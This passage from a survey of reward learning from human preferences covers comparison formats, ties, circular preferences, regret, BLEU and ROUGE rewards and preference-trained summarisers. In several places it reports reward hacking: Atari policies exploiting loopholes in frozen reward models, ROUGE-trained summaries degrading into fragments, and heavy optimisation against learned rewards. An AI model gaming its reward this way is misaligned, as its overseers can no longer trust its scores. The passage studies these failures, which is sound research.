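Clips worked better than single frames, which would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the team used the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length.

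Continuing the comparisons throughout training also mattered. When they were all collected at the start, the policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward models from the end of successful training and used them to train new policies from scratch. In three of nine games, the new policies found loopholes that sharply raised the reward model's score while the game score collapsed. When comparisons continue, raters can mark down a loophole once the policy starts to use it, and the team saw no lasting exploitation under those conditions.

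### Comparisons against scores

Later studies measured what Christiano and colleagues had only reported from experience. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality both by comparing pairs and by scoring items from 1 to 5. The correlation between an annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. Part of the problem with scores was that annotators used the scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. A harsh annotator and a generous one can still make the same choice between two items.

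The advantage was smaller among professional translators. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three people judge each translation in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and only choosing the better of two. The table shows agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

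| | Errors, one translation at a time | Errors, two side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Choosing the better translation without marking errors barely raised agreement, although Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. Agreement rose most when translators saw both translations together and marked the errors in each. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% if they saw them together. Some of the difference may have other causes, because the separate judgements were made a year earlier.

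People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59%, not far above chance, when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that reliability depends as much on how much the outputs differ in quality as on the format of the question.

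Developers now often ask a language model to make these judgements, and the evidence on model judges is more divided. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) strongly favours comparisons. Even its low-end estimates of the reliability of comparisons, 0.82 and 0.93, were above the most that scoring could reach with any number of test items (0.60 to 0.80). In *MENLO* (2025), a study of replies in 47 languages, model judges graded replies better when they saw two at once, even with a detailed guide to each grade. Seeing a second reply helped more than seeing three graded examples.

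In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion. They took the reply that a model judge had ranked lower and rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges reversed their verdict in about 35% of cases when they compared replies, and in 9% when they scored each one separately. This alone doesn't show that scores are better, because a judge that gave nearly every reply the same score would rarely reverse a verdict. In a more telling test, a program had confirmed that both replies followed every formatting instruction, so the right verdict was a tie. Judges that scored the replies separately gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, while judges that compared them declared a tie in only 2% to 7%.

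*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a similar problem. Two model judges gave competing replies average scores less than 0.4 points apart on a ten-point scale. When forced to choose between the replies, the judges still picked a winner, but often picked a different one when asked again.

These findings are compatible because putting two outputs side by side makes any difference between them more noticeable, whether or not it matters. That helps when one output is better and does harm when they are equally good. Order also affects the result. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its reply first, and up to 25 points more often in the worst case. Developers can cancel this effect by showing each pair in both orders, but they have no equally simple remedy for the effect of an assertive tone.

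Some decisions need a score, even a flawed one. A comparison can put reply A ahead of reply B when both are useless, so a developer can't use it to decide whether A is good enough to send. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton, 2025) combines the two formats by giving the judge machine-written summaries as reference points while it scores a new summary. The resulting scores matched human judgement about as well as the best comparison methods did.

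The feedback format can affect which output people prefer, as well as how reliable their judgments are. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored the same replies singly and in pairs, and the two methods gave different results in 58% of 500 comparisons. The study suggests that people attend to different qualities when they see two replies together.

### Ties and circular preferences

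Raters can't always choose, so Christiano and colleagues let them press "tie", which counted as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which discarded the pair. Ties are common in judgements of chatbots. According to *TODO* (2024), they made up 29.4% of the judgements in one public collection from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two unnamed models.

How developers count ties affects the reward. Suppose that 40 of 100 raters choose A, 20 choose B and 40 call it a tie. If the developers drop the ties, A has two thirds of the votes and the Bradley-Terry reward gap is log 2, or 0.69. If they split the ties evenly, A has 60% and the gap is 0.41. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties in Chatbot Arena are most common between models of similar quality, and that dropping them makes narrow leads look wider than they are.

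Raters sometimes call a tie even when they find the pair easy to judge. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), ties were over a third more likely than usual on the easiest questions and on the most objective ones, probably because both models gave the right answer. On other tasks, raters disagree about what counts as a tie. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of people judged which of two dialogues would satisfy a user better. They agreed 47% of the time with ties included and 65% with ties excluded.

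Preferences can also run in a circle. Suppose one rater ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A two-thirds majority calls for a gap of 0.69, but no set of rewards can provide that gap all the way round, because

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

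The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three replies the same reward, which predicts an even split on every pair. A better formula would describe these choices more accurately but would not produce a winner, because for each reply, a majority prefers one of the other two.

A circle becomes more likely as the number of replies grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves this by dividing the replies into separate groups of three. If each group forms a circle with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one circle among n replies is at least 1 − (1 − p)^(n/3) when n is a multiple of three. For example, three raters who rank three replies at random produce a circle with probability 1/18, so with 30 replies the chance of a circle is at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or about 44%. Real raters don't rank at random, and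 circles become rarer as raters agree more.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes earlier evidence of circular preferences in people, but most of the recent measurements are of model judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), three models that judged long answers had circular preferences at rates from 4.7% to 15.3%. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found that most circles came from a few documents, typically those whose summaries differed only subtly. Similarly, in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo's preferences became less consistent as the systems it compared got closer in quality, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent throughout. Some of these circles may arise in the same way as the one among the three raters, because *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows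 that a single model can produce circles if it switches between several orderings that are each consistent.

Ties, circular preferences and reversals occur mostly when outputs are close in quality. Choosing the worse of two such outputs does little harm by itself. But if a policy's outputs become more alike as it improves, comparisons will become less reliable.

### What a comparison leaves out

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information. A rater who answers every four seconds therefore provides at most 900 bits an hour, and Ibarz and colleagues estimate the real figure at a few hundred. The choice leaves out how strongly the rater preferred the output, why they preferred it, and anything they couldn't see.

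In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no method that learns only from choices can always find the better model, because choices don't record how strong each preference is. Suppose model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B has slightly better wording on two others, each worth 0.2. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better by 99.6 overall.

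The Bradley-Terry formula can't show how strongly raters prefer one output to another when nearly all of them agree, as with the parked car and the crash. Nearly everyone will prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula would give these two improvements about the same value.

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. If the answer is w, the reward model learns to reduce

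(r(better reply) − r(worse reply) − w)²

They collected answers from five raters on more than 25,000 pairs, and the raters reported that naming a price took 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone. A model fitted to the prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than one fitted to the choices, partly because only the first model had seen any prices. More importantly, policies trained on the prices also did better on Arena-Hard, a standard test of chatbot replies. Nobody actually paid, so the prices may not match what people would give up, but the method adds a good deal of information for little extra time.

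The reasons for a preference are harder to recover. One rater may choose a reply because it is correct and another may choose the same reply because it is short, so the reward model has to infer from many pairs which feature mattered. Song and colleagues' translators marked errors, which records some of those reasons but takes longer than choosing between outputs.

Comparing clips also leaves out what happens outside them. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to judge only what they saw and to ignore how the policy had got into its situation. People may find this hard, which has led to a dispute about what their choices mean.

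### Reward so far or quality of decisions

When Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model, they assumed that raters favour the clip with the larger total reward, which researchers call its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by regret. Write V for the value of a situation, meaning the total reward that the best policy would still earn from there. If chance plays no part, then

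regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

A clip in which every action is the best available has zero regret, and every mistake adds to it.

Suppose a crash gives a reward of −100 and a scrape gives −1. In one clip, a car starts in a safe position and speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends before the impact but after it has become unavoidable. Its partial return is 0, and its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. In the other clip, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape, the best result still possible. Its partial return is −1, and its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. The first clip is therefore better by partial return, but the second is better by regret. Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second.

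They tested the two assumptions with a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van gained 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 per move depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts, drove the van themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

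Guessing at 50/50 would have given an average prediction loss of 0.69. Partial return lowered the loss to 0.62 and regret lowered it to 0.57, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 54% and 57% for the participants' actual choices. Regret therefore described the choices better, but neither described them very well. Rewards learned under the regret assumption led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences to learn from, though both assumptions worked with enough data.

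Regret also has a theoretical advantage. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the partial return of two equally long clips by the same amount, so choices based on partial return can't reveal the constant. Such constants were harmless for chatbot replies. But in a maze that ends at the exit, the best policy under a reward of −1 per step is to leave as quickly as possible, while adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, and the best policy is then to stay inside forever. Choices based on regret would differ between the two cases. But to choose by regret, raters have to recognise good decisions, which is hard if they don't know the task well.

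In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change how raters choose, using the same kind of delivery game. Showing people each path's partial return or its regret moved their choices towards whichever quantity they saw. In practice, developers can't display these numbers because they don't know the true reward, so the team also trained people to work out one quantity or the other, which changed their choices too. When people then judged a new game with a spaceship, the training in partial return still had an effect but the training in regret did not, perhaps because regret is more tiring to compute. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant only for some assumptions and settings.

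The team also considered tasks that involve luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a poor decision with a good outcome. The purchase is a mistake when measured by regret, averaged over what could have happened. Another measure, the change in expected return, includes the winnings and the buyer's improved prospects. If a developer asks only which clip is better, each rater has to decide whether to judge the decision or the outcome.

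For single chatbot replies, the dispute mostly disappears. Two replies to the same prompt have the same starting value, and nothing follows them, so their ending values are both zero. The difference in regret is then

(V(start) − r(B)) − (V(start) − r(A)) = r(A) − r(B)

which is also the difference in partial return. The distinction returns when raters see only part of a longer task, such as ten minutes of an AI agent's work on a program. They may then reward visible progress or sound preparation, and developers should say which they want.

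### Adding demonstrations

If people can demonstrate a task, developers can train the policy to imitate them without collecting comparisons. A demonstration contains much more information than a single comparison, but it also includes the demonstrator's mistakes, and a policy trained only by imitation can't do much better than the person it copies.

Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab used demonstrations to estimate the reward roughly and comparisons to refine the estimate. Fifteen people trained a robot arm with this combined method and with demonstrations alone, and the researchers tested both results on a slightly different layout. In one example, the arm trained on demonstrations alone avoided the obstacle but made no attempt to reach the pad. Participants overwhelmingly rated the combined method's results as better, but didn't find it easier to use. The software took about 45 seconds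 to choose each new pair, and one participant had trouble telling what the pairs were meant to distinguish.

Ibarz and colleagues ran a fuller test on nine Atari games, mostly with simulated raters. They trained policies on demonstrations from an expert game tester, on comparisons, or on both. With demonstrations and only about 1,000 comparisons, the policy beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. It also outscored human players at Pong and Enduro, which even perfect imitation could not have done. The demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the demonstrator was relatively poor.

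In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require exploration, the policy made no progress from comparisons alone because its clips never showed anything worth preferring. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Private Eye, however, adding comparisons made the policy much worse than pure imitation unless the demonstrations were also used as examples of preferred clips.

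Raters in these experiments sometimes tried to help the policy by favouring clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This worked in Beamrider, but in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong it produced rewards that trapped the policy in repetitive behaviour. Demonstrations guided exploration more reliably because they show a whole route to the goal. Ouyang and colleagues also started with imitation when they trained chatbots.

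## Summaries, translations and creative writing

Christiano and colleagues could check their policies against a true reward, but nobody has one for prose. Since the early 2000s, translation and summarisation researchers have instead used BLEU and ROUGE, two formulas that count the words a text shares with a reference text. When developers train on either formula, it becomes a hand-written reward, and early work on learning from preferences in language was largely a reaction to the results of that training.

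### Counting shared words

To calculate BLEU, a program lists every run of one, two, three and four consecutive words in a translation. It then works out what share of the runs of each length also occurs in the reference. If these shares are p₁ to p₄, the usual score is

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B penalises short translations. For a translation of c words and a reference of r words, B is 1 if c is larger than r and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, so a translation half as long as the reference keeps only 37% of its score. With several references, a run counts if it occurs in any of them.

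ROUGE, the usual formula for scoring summaries, measures the share of the reference that appears in the summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers often combine this share with the share of the summary that appears in the reference.

Suppose the reference is "The court ordered the landlord to return the deposit". One system writes "The judge told the landlord to give the deposit back", which is a good paraphrase. Another writes "The court ordered the tenant to return the deposit", which changes only one word but names the wrong party.

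The faulty copy matches the reference on 8 of its 9 words, 6 of 8 word pairs, 4 of 7 runs of three words and 2 of 6 runs of four. The paraphrase matches on 6 of 10 words, 3 of 9 pairs, 1 of 8 runs of three and 0 of 7 runs of four. BLEU multiplies these shares, so the paraphrase scores zero because it has no matching run of four.

| | BLEU | GLEU | ROUGE-1 (share of reference words found) |
|---|---|---|---|
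| Good paraphrase | 0 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Faulty copy | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

BLEU is meant for whole documents, where some run of four words nearly always matches. For single sentences, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, used a variant called GLEU. It pools all runs of one to four words, calculates the share of the output's runs that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output, and takes the smaller of the two. The paraphrase has 10 matches among its 34 runs, so it scores 0.29 instead of zero, but the faulty copy still scores much higher.

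In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) review the known weaknesses of BLEU. Rearranging the phrases of a translation may hardly change its score, and a phrase that doesn't match the reference counts the same whether it is a synonym or a disastrous mistake. These weaknesses matter less when one system is much better than another. But among the few best systems in a 2019 translation competition, the correlation between human judgement and almost every automatic metric fell to zero or below. This is a serious problem for a reward, because training is meant to produce translations as good as the best systems' and then better ones.

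### Training on the count

Translation systems of the time learned to give the reference translation a high probability, which did not teach them which of two imperfect translations is worse. Wu and colleagues therefore added a reinforcement learning stage with GLEU as the reward. They also asked people fluent in both languages to score the English-to-French translations from 0 to 6. Each neural system in the table combines eight models.

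| System | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | not given | 4.82 |

In Wu and colleagues' translation experiments, reinforcement learning raised BLEU by 0.81 but left the human score almost unchanged. They suggested that 500 sentences may have been too small a sample, that the gain in BLEU may have been too small for people to notice, or that BLEU may not match what people value in a translation. Between the phrase-based system and the first neural one, the human score rose by roughly 0.18 points for each point of BLEU. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 would raise the human score by about 0.14, which a test of 500 sentences might not reliably detect. The team doubted the benefit enough to leave reinforcement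 learning out of its experiments on Google's own production data.

The evidence from summarisation is much clearer. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained one model to imitate reference summaries of news articles, one to maximise ROUGE-L, and one on a mixture of both objectives. Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

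| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE-L alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the least readable summaries. Its summary of an article about a motor race scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the imitating model's, even though it ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Stray words barely lower the score if some of them occur in the reference. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, nearly all the summaries ran to the maximum length and many stopped mid-sentence.

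The last row of the table shows that training on ROUGE-L, with imitation to keep the language natural, produced the best summaries of the three by both human measures. ROUGE-L carried some information about which facts belong in a summary, but almost none about how to write a sentence. The KL penalty in later systems serves a similar purpose to the imitation here.

Shu and colleagues tried a compromise between a formula and a reward model. They trained a translation system on BLEURT, a neural network that compares a translation with a reference, as BLEU does, but learns from human ratings how to score the difference. Across three language pairs, human judges found that the new translations covered more of the meaning than the original system's in 23% of cases and less in 17%. They rated the two systems almost even on adequacy (24% against 22%) and exactly even on fluency. Yet the BLEU score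 for Japanese to English fell from 28.8 to 20.8, which would normally suggest that the system had got much worse.

Shu and colleagues conclude that training on a metric helps if the metric reflects human preferences, but their results support this only weakly. The policy they trained on a form of BLEU also beat the original system, with better adequacy in 26% of cases and worse in 16%. In a direct comparison, the BLEURT policy did slightly better than the BLEU policy in adequacy and coverage. The large fall in BLEU is stronger evidence that word overlap can miss qualities readers notice than that BLEURT captures those qualities.

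### Learning a style from 5,000 choices

Ziegler and colleagues began with tasks that had no reference. They gave GPT-2 a short passage from a book and had it write roughly the next sentence. Raters picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations or, for a separate policy, the most "vividly descriptive".

Picking one of four needs a small extension of the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability of choosing continuation i becomes

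P(i) = exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2)) + exp(r(3)) + exp(r(4)))

With only two options, this formula is the same as the original. With four continuations, if one has a reward of 1 and the other three have 0, it predicts that 48% of raters will choose the one with the higher reward. As with rankings, showing several outputs at once saves reading time.

After 5,000 such choices, raters preferred the trained policy to the original model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Policies trained on 20,000 choices were no better. For happiness, the team also trained a policy on a cheaper reward, the score from a classifier that had learned to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. Raters preferred the policy trained on human choices to this one in 77% of cases. The classifier had presumably learned what satisfied customers write, which is only loosely related to a happy scene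 in a novel.

The trained policy also conveyed happiness in an obvious way. Ziegler and colleagues printed three random continuations of an opening in which three people walk up to a police constable at a counter, and a policeman smiles in all three. Raters judged only how happy each sentence was, and the instructions didn't ask for variety, so a smile was a safe way to win the comparison.

### Copying that raters liked

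The same team then collected 60,000 choices between summaries of Reddit posts and another 60,000 between summaries of news articles. The policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. They were selective about what they copied and rarely took openings such as "Hi everyone", but the original model had skipped those too.

Raters preferred the trained policy's summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they slightly preferred a program that just copied the first three sentences of the source, choosing its output over the policy's for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

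One of the two explanations that Ziegler and colleagues give is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told raters to penalise false statements and repetition, but said nothing about copying. The original model sometimes copied, and because those summaries were accurate, training reinforced the habit. The team's own check of 30 summaries of each kind supports this. The source supported every statement in 26 of the copying policies' 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of their 30 news summaries. A model trained to imitate the reference summaries paraphrased much more, and only 8 of its Reddit summaries and 19 of its news summaries were fully supported. It often swapped names or merged separate events.

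That explanation doesn't account for raters preferring copied text to a competent human summary. The other explanation is that some raters took a shortcut by mainly looking for copying, because seeing that a sentence comes from the source is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is true. The researchers found out too late because they were collecting choices continuously while the policy trained, which made quality control difficult.

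The agreement figures fit this account. When the researchers picked the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the raters only 46% of the time. On the happiness task, they agreed with the raters 38% of the time. Guessing would give 25% agreement. The reward model had learned the raters' choices well enough, but those choices differed somewhat from the ones the researchers wanted.

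ROUGE ranked the copying policies below the models that imitated references, but raters preferred the copying policies 97% of the time for Reddit and 80% for news. Neither ranking was fully right, because ROUGE didn't detect the false statements in the paraphrases, and raters either didn't notice or didn't mind that the copying policies were hardly summarising.

### Better supervision of the raters

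Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, changed how they worked with raters. They collected choices in large batches between rounds of training the model, trained every rater, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking the raters' choices against their own. Raters then agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. These figures are for choices between two summaries, where random guessing would give 50% agreement, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

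The new raters no longer rewarded copying for its own sake. In the earlier study, raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human reference 97% of the time, but in the new study such simple extracts did poorly on Reddit. For news, raters still preferred the first three sentences to the references, and the researchers mostly agreed when they checked by hand. Journalists put the main facts at the top, while people on Reddit often reach the main point later. The studies also filtered their posts differently, so better supervision may not explain the whole change.

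The final collection had 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human references 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate references, 43% of the time. A policy with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, and raters gave 45% of its summaries the top score of 7, compared with 23% of the references.

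Some of this advantage came from length, because the trained policies wrote longer summaries within the limit of 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, the preference for their policies over the references fell by about five percentage points, to roughly 65% for the larger policy. Length also explained about a third of that policy's lead over a model of the same size trained by imitation. A longer summary can cover more, so a preference for length isn't necessarily a mistake, but a developer could have made the summaries longer without collecting any comparisons.

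The reward model could detect the kind of error that word overlap misses. The team reversed the roles of the people in reference summaries, much as the faulty copy above confuses landlord and tenant. The larger reward model, which was given the post but no reference for comparison, scored the original version higher 97% of the time. It was less reliable when people had improved a summary by shortening it. It scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while human judges preferred that version 76% of the time.

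To compare the reward model with ROUGE as training targets, the team had a model write many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more summaries optimises harder for the score. With ROUGE, quality as judged by people peaked early and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models. ROUGE matched raters' preferences on about 57% of pairs from the imitating models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs from the policies trained on human feedback. The reward models matched raters' preferences on 62% of those pairs.

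The learned reward also failed when optimised too heavily. In a separate test with an earlier reward model, the team varied the strength of the KL penalty. Light training improved the summaries, but more training made them worse, and after the heaviest training, people preferred the summaries that the reward model scored lower. The learned reward allowed much more improvement than ROUGE before this happened, but the team still needed human judgments to know when to stop.

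Reinforcement learning for the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days, and collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time and a good deal of the researchers'. Because of this, Stiennon and colleagues couldn't put the same effort into collecting new human-written summaries for a model to imitate. The study therefore shows that learning from comparisons works better than imitating the summaries Reddit users happened to write, but it doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of raters' time than writing good examples.

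### Literary preferences

These studies are now dated, because general chatbots summarise and translate fluently. Recent research on rewards for prose has moved to creative writing, where good answers have even fewer words in common, so a developer can't specify which words a better story should contain.

*LitBench* is a collection of preferences between stories, based on votes by Reddit users. *LitBench* (2025) reports that reward models trained on it predict preferences better than general language models without that training. On newly generated stories, however, the reward models still disagreed with people about 40% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so they are not reliable judges, though they may still be useful for training. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of stories, but if the mistakes all favour the same thing, such as length or a twist ending, the policy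 will learn to produce it.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance and the research community M-A-P, tested reward models on pairs of texts with no obvious errors. Twenty language models wrote texts in 51 genres, from poems to advertising copy, in English and Chinese. A filter removed texts with bad grammar, factual errors or obvious departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality, and the team kept 1,800 pairs in which at least two of three annotators agreed which text was better. Four conventional reward models picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average, and 14 general language models did so 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

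The paper concludes that current preference training mostly teaches models to detect errors. It contrasts these results with an accuracy of 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, a figure that comes from one model in one language. The three models of this type averaged about 65% across both languages, and one was at chance in Chinese. General models that reason at length did no better than those that don't, so it is hard to attribute the reward models' accuracy to the reasoning itself.

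The low figure for conventional reward models also needs caution. One of the four is a reward model for mathematics. Two of them have identical English scores in seven of the eight groups of genres, which looks like a copying mistake. *Beyond Correctness* also stresses how unstable the models are, with one scoring 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-play. But nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so that group probably contains only about 11 pairs, and differences this large could be due to chance. The paper does show that a reward model built for other purposes can't be trusted to recognise good creative writing, but not that a model trained on literary preferences would fail.

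Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, trained a reward model that reads the prompt, writes criteria for that task (such as suspense for a thriller or warmth for a greeting card) and then picks the better of two texts. They trained it on 43,000 pairs from *LitBench* and 6,000 pairs of short greetings. The largest version scored 80.7% on *LitBench*, up from 68.8% before training, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.1% with no special training. Part of its lead over Claude may come from learning the tastes of one community, since the training pairs and the test came from the same collection.

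The policy never sees a reference text. It writes several texts for each prompt, and the reward model compares each one with another chosen at random from the same group. The winner of a comparison gets 2 points and the loser gets −2. If a text would beat a share q of the others, its average reward is

2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2

so a text that beats three quarters of its group gets 1 on average. This reward measures only rank within the group. The best of eight dull poems does as well as the best of eight brilliant ones, and progress depends on the policy's standards rising as its own texts improve.

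Wei and colleagues combined preferences with rules they wrote themselves. They wanted the policy to plan long pieces in an outline and to write short ones directly, so one rule deducts 5 points when it does the opposite. This penalty outweighs any judgement of quality. A poem that wins its comparison but began with an outline gets 2 − 5 = −3, while a poem that loses without one gets −2. Other rules penalise long pieces that are too short and short pieces that are too long. The preferences then only have to cover whether anyone would want to read the result, which a program can't check.

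### The return of the reference text

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that BLEU works much better than its reputation suggests, which makes it an unexpected alternative to learning from comparisons. The paper used 889 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and had strong language models write reference replies to the same prompts. With five references per prompt, the reply with the higher BLEU score was the user's choice 74.2% of the time. Two good reward models matched the user's choice 76.7% and 77.6% of the time, and always choosing the longer reply matched it 65.1% of the time. BLEU's accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the reference. With one reference from a strong model, agreement was above 72%, but with one from a very small model it was 60.9%, worse than choosing by length.

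They then used BLEU as the reward for reinforcement learning, mostly on writing-related prompts. The resulting policy was nearly as good as one trained on a reward model, and it was more factually accurate in two of three tests. Overlap can help because, in one of their examples, a correct reply to a question about the world's population in 2000 shares the figure 6.1 billion with the reference, and a wrong reply doesn't. Chang and colleagues credit the change since 2016 to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. A model that already writes fluently is less likely to start producing broken fragments that score well.

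BLEU did much worse in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Both teams trained Qwen2.5-7B and averaged its scores over several benchmarks, but the benchmarks differ, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Training | Chang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 11.6 |
| Imitation of references | 40.0 | 36.3 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 31.6 |
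| Reward model | 45.9 | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style checks | not tested | 39.8 |

The choice of prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Chang and colleagues trained on the 5,000 prompts where the starting model's BLEU score was lowest, after finding that BLEU works best on such prompts. Jiang and colleagues picked 10,000 prompts at random and also used a newer reward model. BLEU can evidently be a good reward under some conditions, but a developer can't rely on it.

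The last row is Jiang and colleagues' own method, which replaces BLEU with a more selective count. A language model reads the reference, lists the points that a good reply must make, and picks out a few keywords for each. The content score for a point is

(longest series of keywords in the same order in both texts) / (number of keywords in whichever text has more)

Suppose the keywords for a reply to the tenant are "itemised", "writing" and "tribunal". A reply that uses only the first and last gets 2/3. A reply that uses all three six times each gets 3/18, so repeating keywords lowers the score. The rest of the wording can vary, because the keywords make up only about 15% of the reference. Small programs, also written by a language model, check style features such as length and formatting, and the reward is the average of the content and style scores. The keyword count still doesn't distinguish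 a reply that recommends a tribunal from one that warns against it.

This method beat the reward model by 2.5 points on average. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks that test whether a reply follows explicit instructions, where it led by 4.6 and 5.6 points. It led by 0.8 and 1.4 points on two tests based on which reply a judge prefers. These results are what one would expect from a reward made of keywords and format checks, which helps most where the requirements can be listed.

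The evidence on creative writing is weaker than it looks. On the creative tasks in one benchmark, a language model gave Chang and colleagues' policies 66.7 when trained with BLEU and 67.2 when trained with a reward model. *Beyond Correctness* found similar judges barely better than chance on creative quality. In Chang and colleagues' only human test, two of them compared 120 pairs of general replies without knowing which policy wrote which. One rated the BLEU policy's reply at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Ties count as "at least as good", so the second person preferred the reward model policy's reply in 47.5% of pairs and the BLEU policy's in at most 52.5%.

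These methods also rely on human preferences that others have collected. The strongest references came from commercial models such as Claude and GPT-4o, which their developers had already trained with human feedback, so the references reflect some of what those models' raters liked. Using such references is a sensible way to train a small model without collecting new preferences, but a developer trying to improve on the best existing writer has no better writer to supply them.

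### Where comparisons earn their cost

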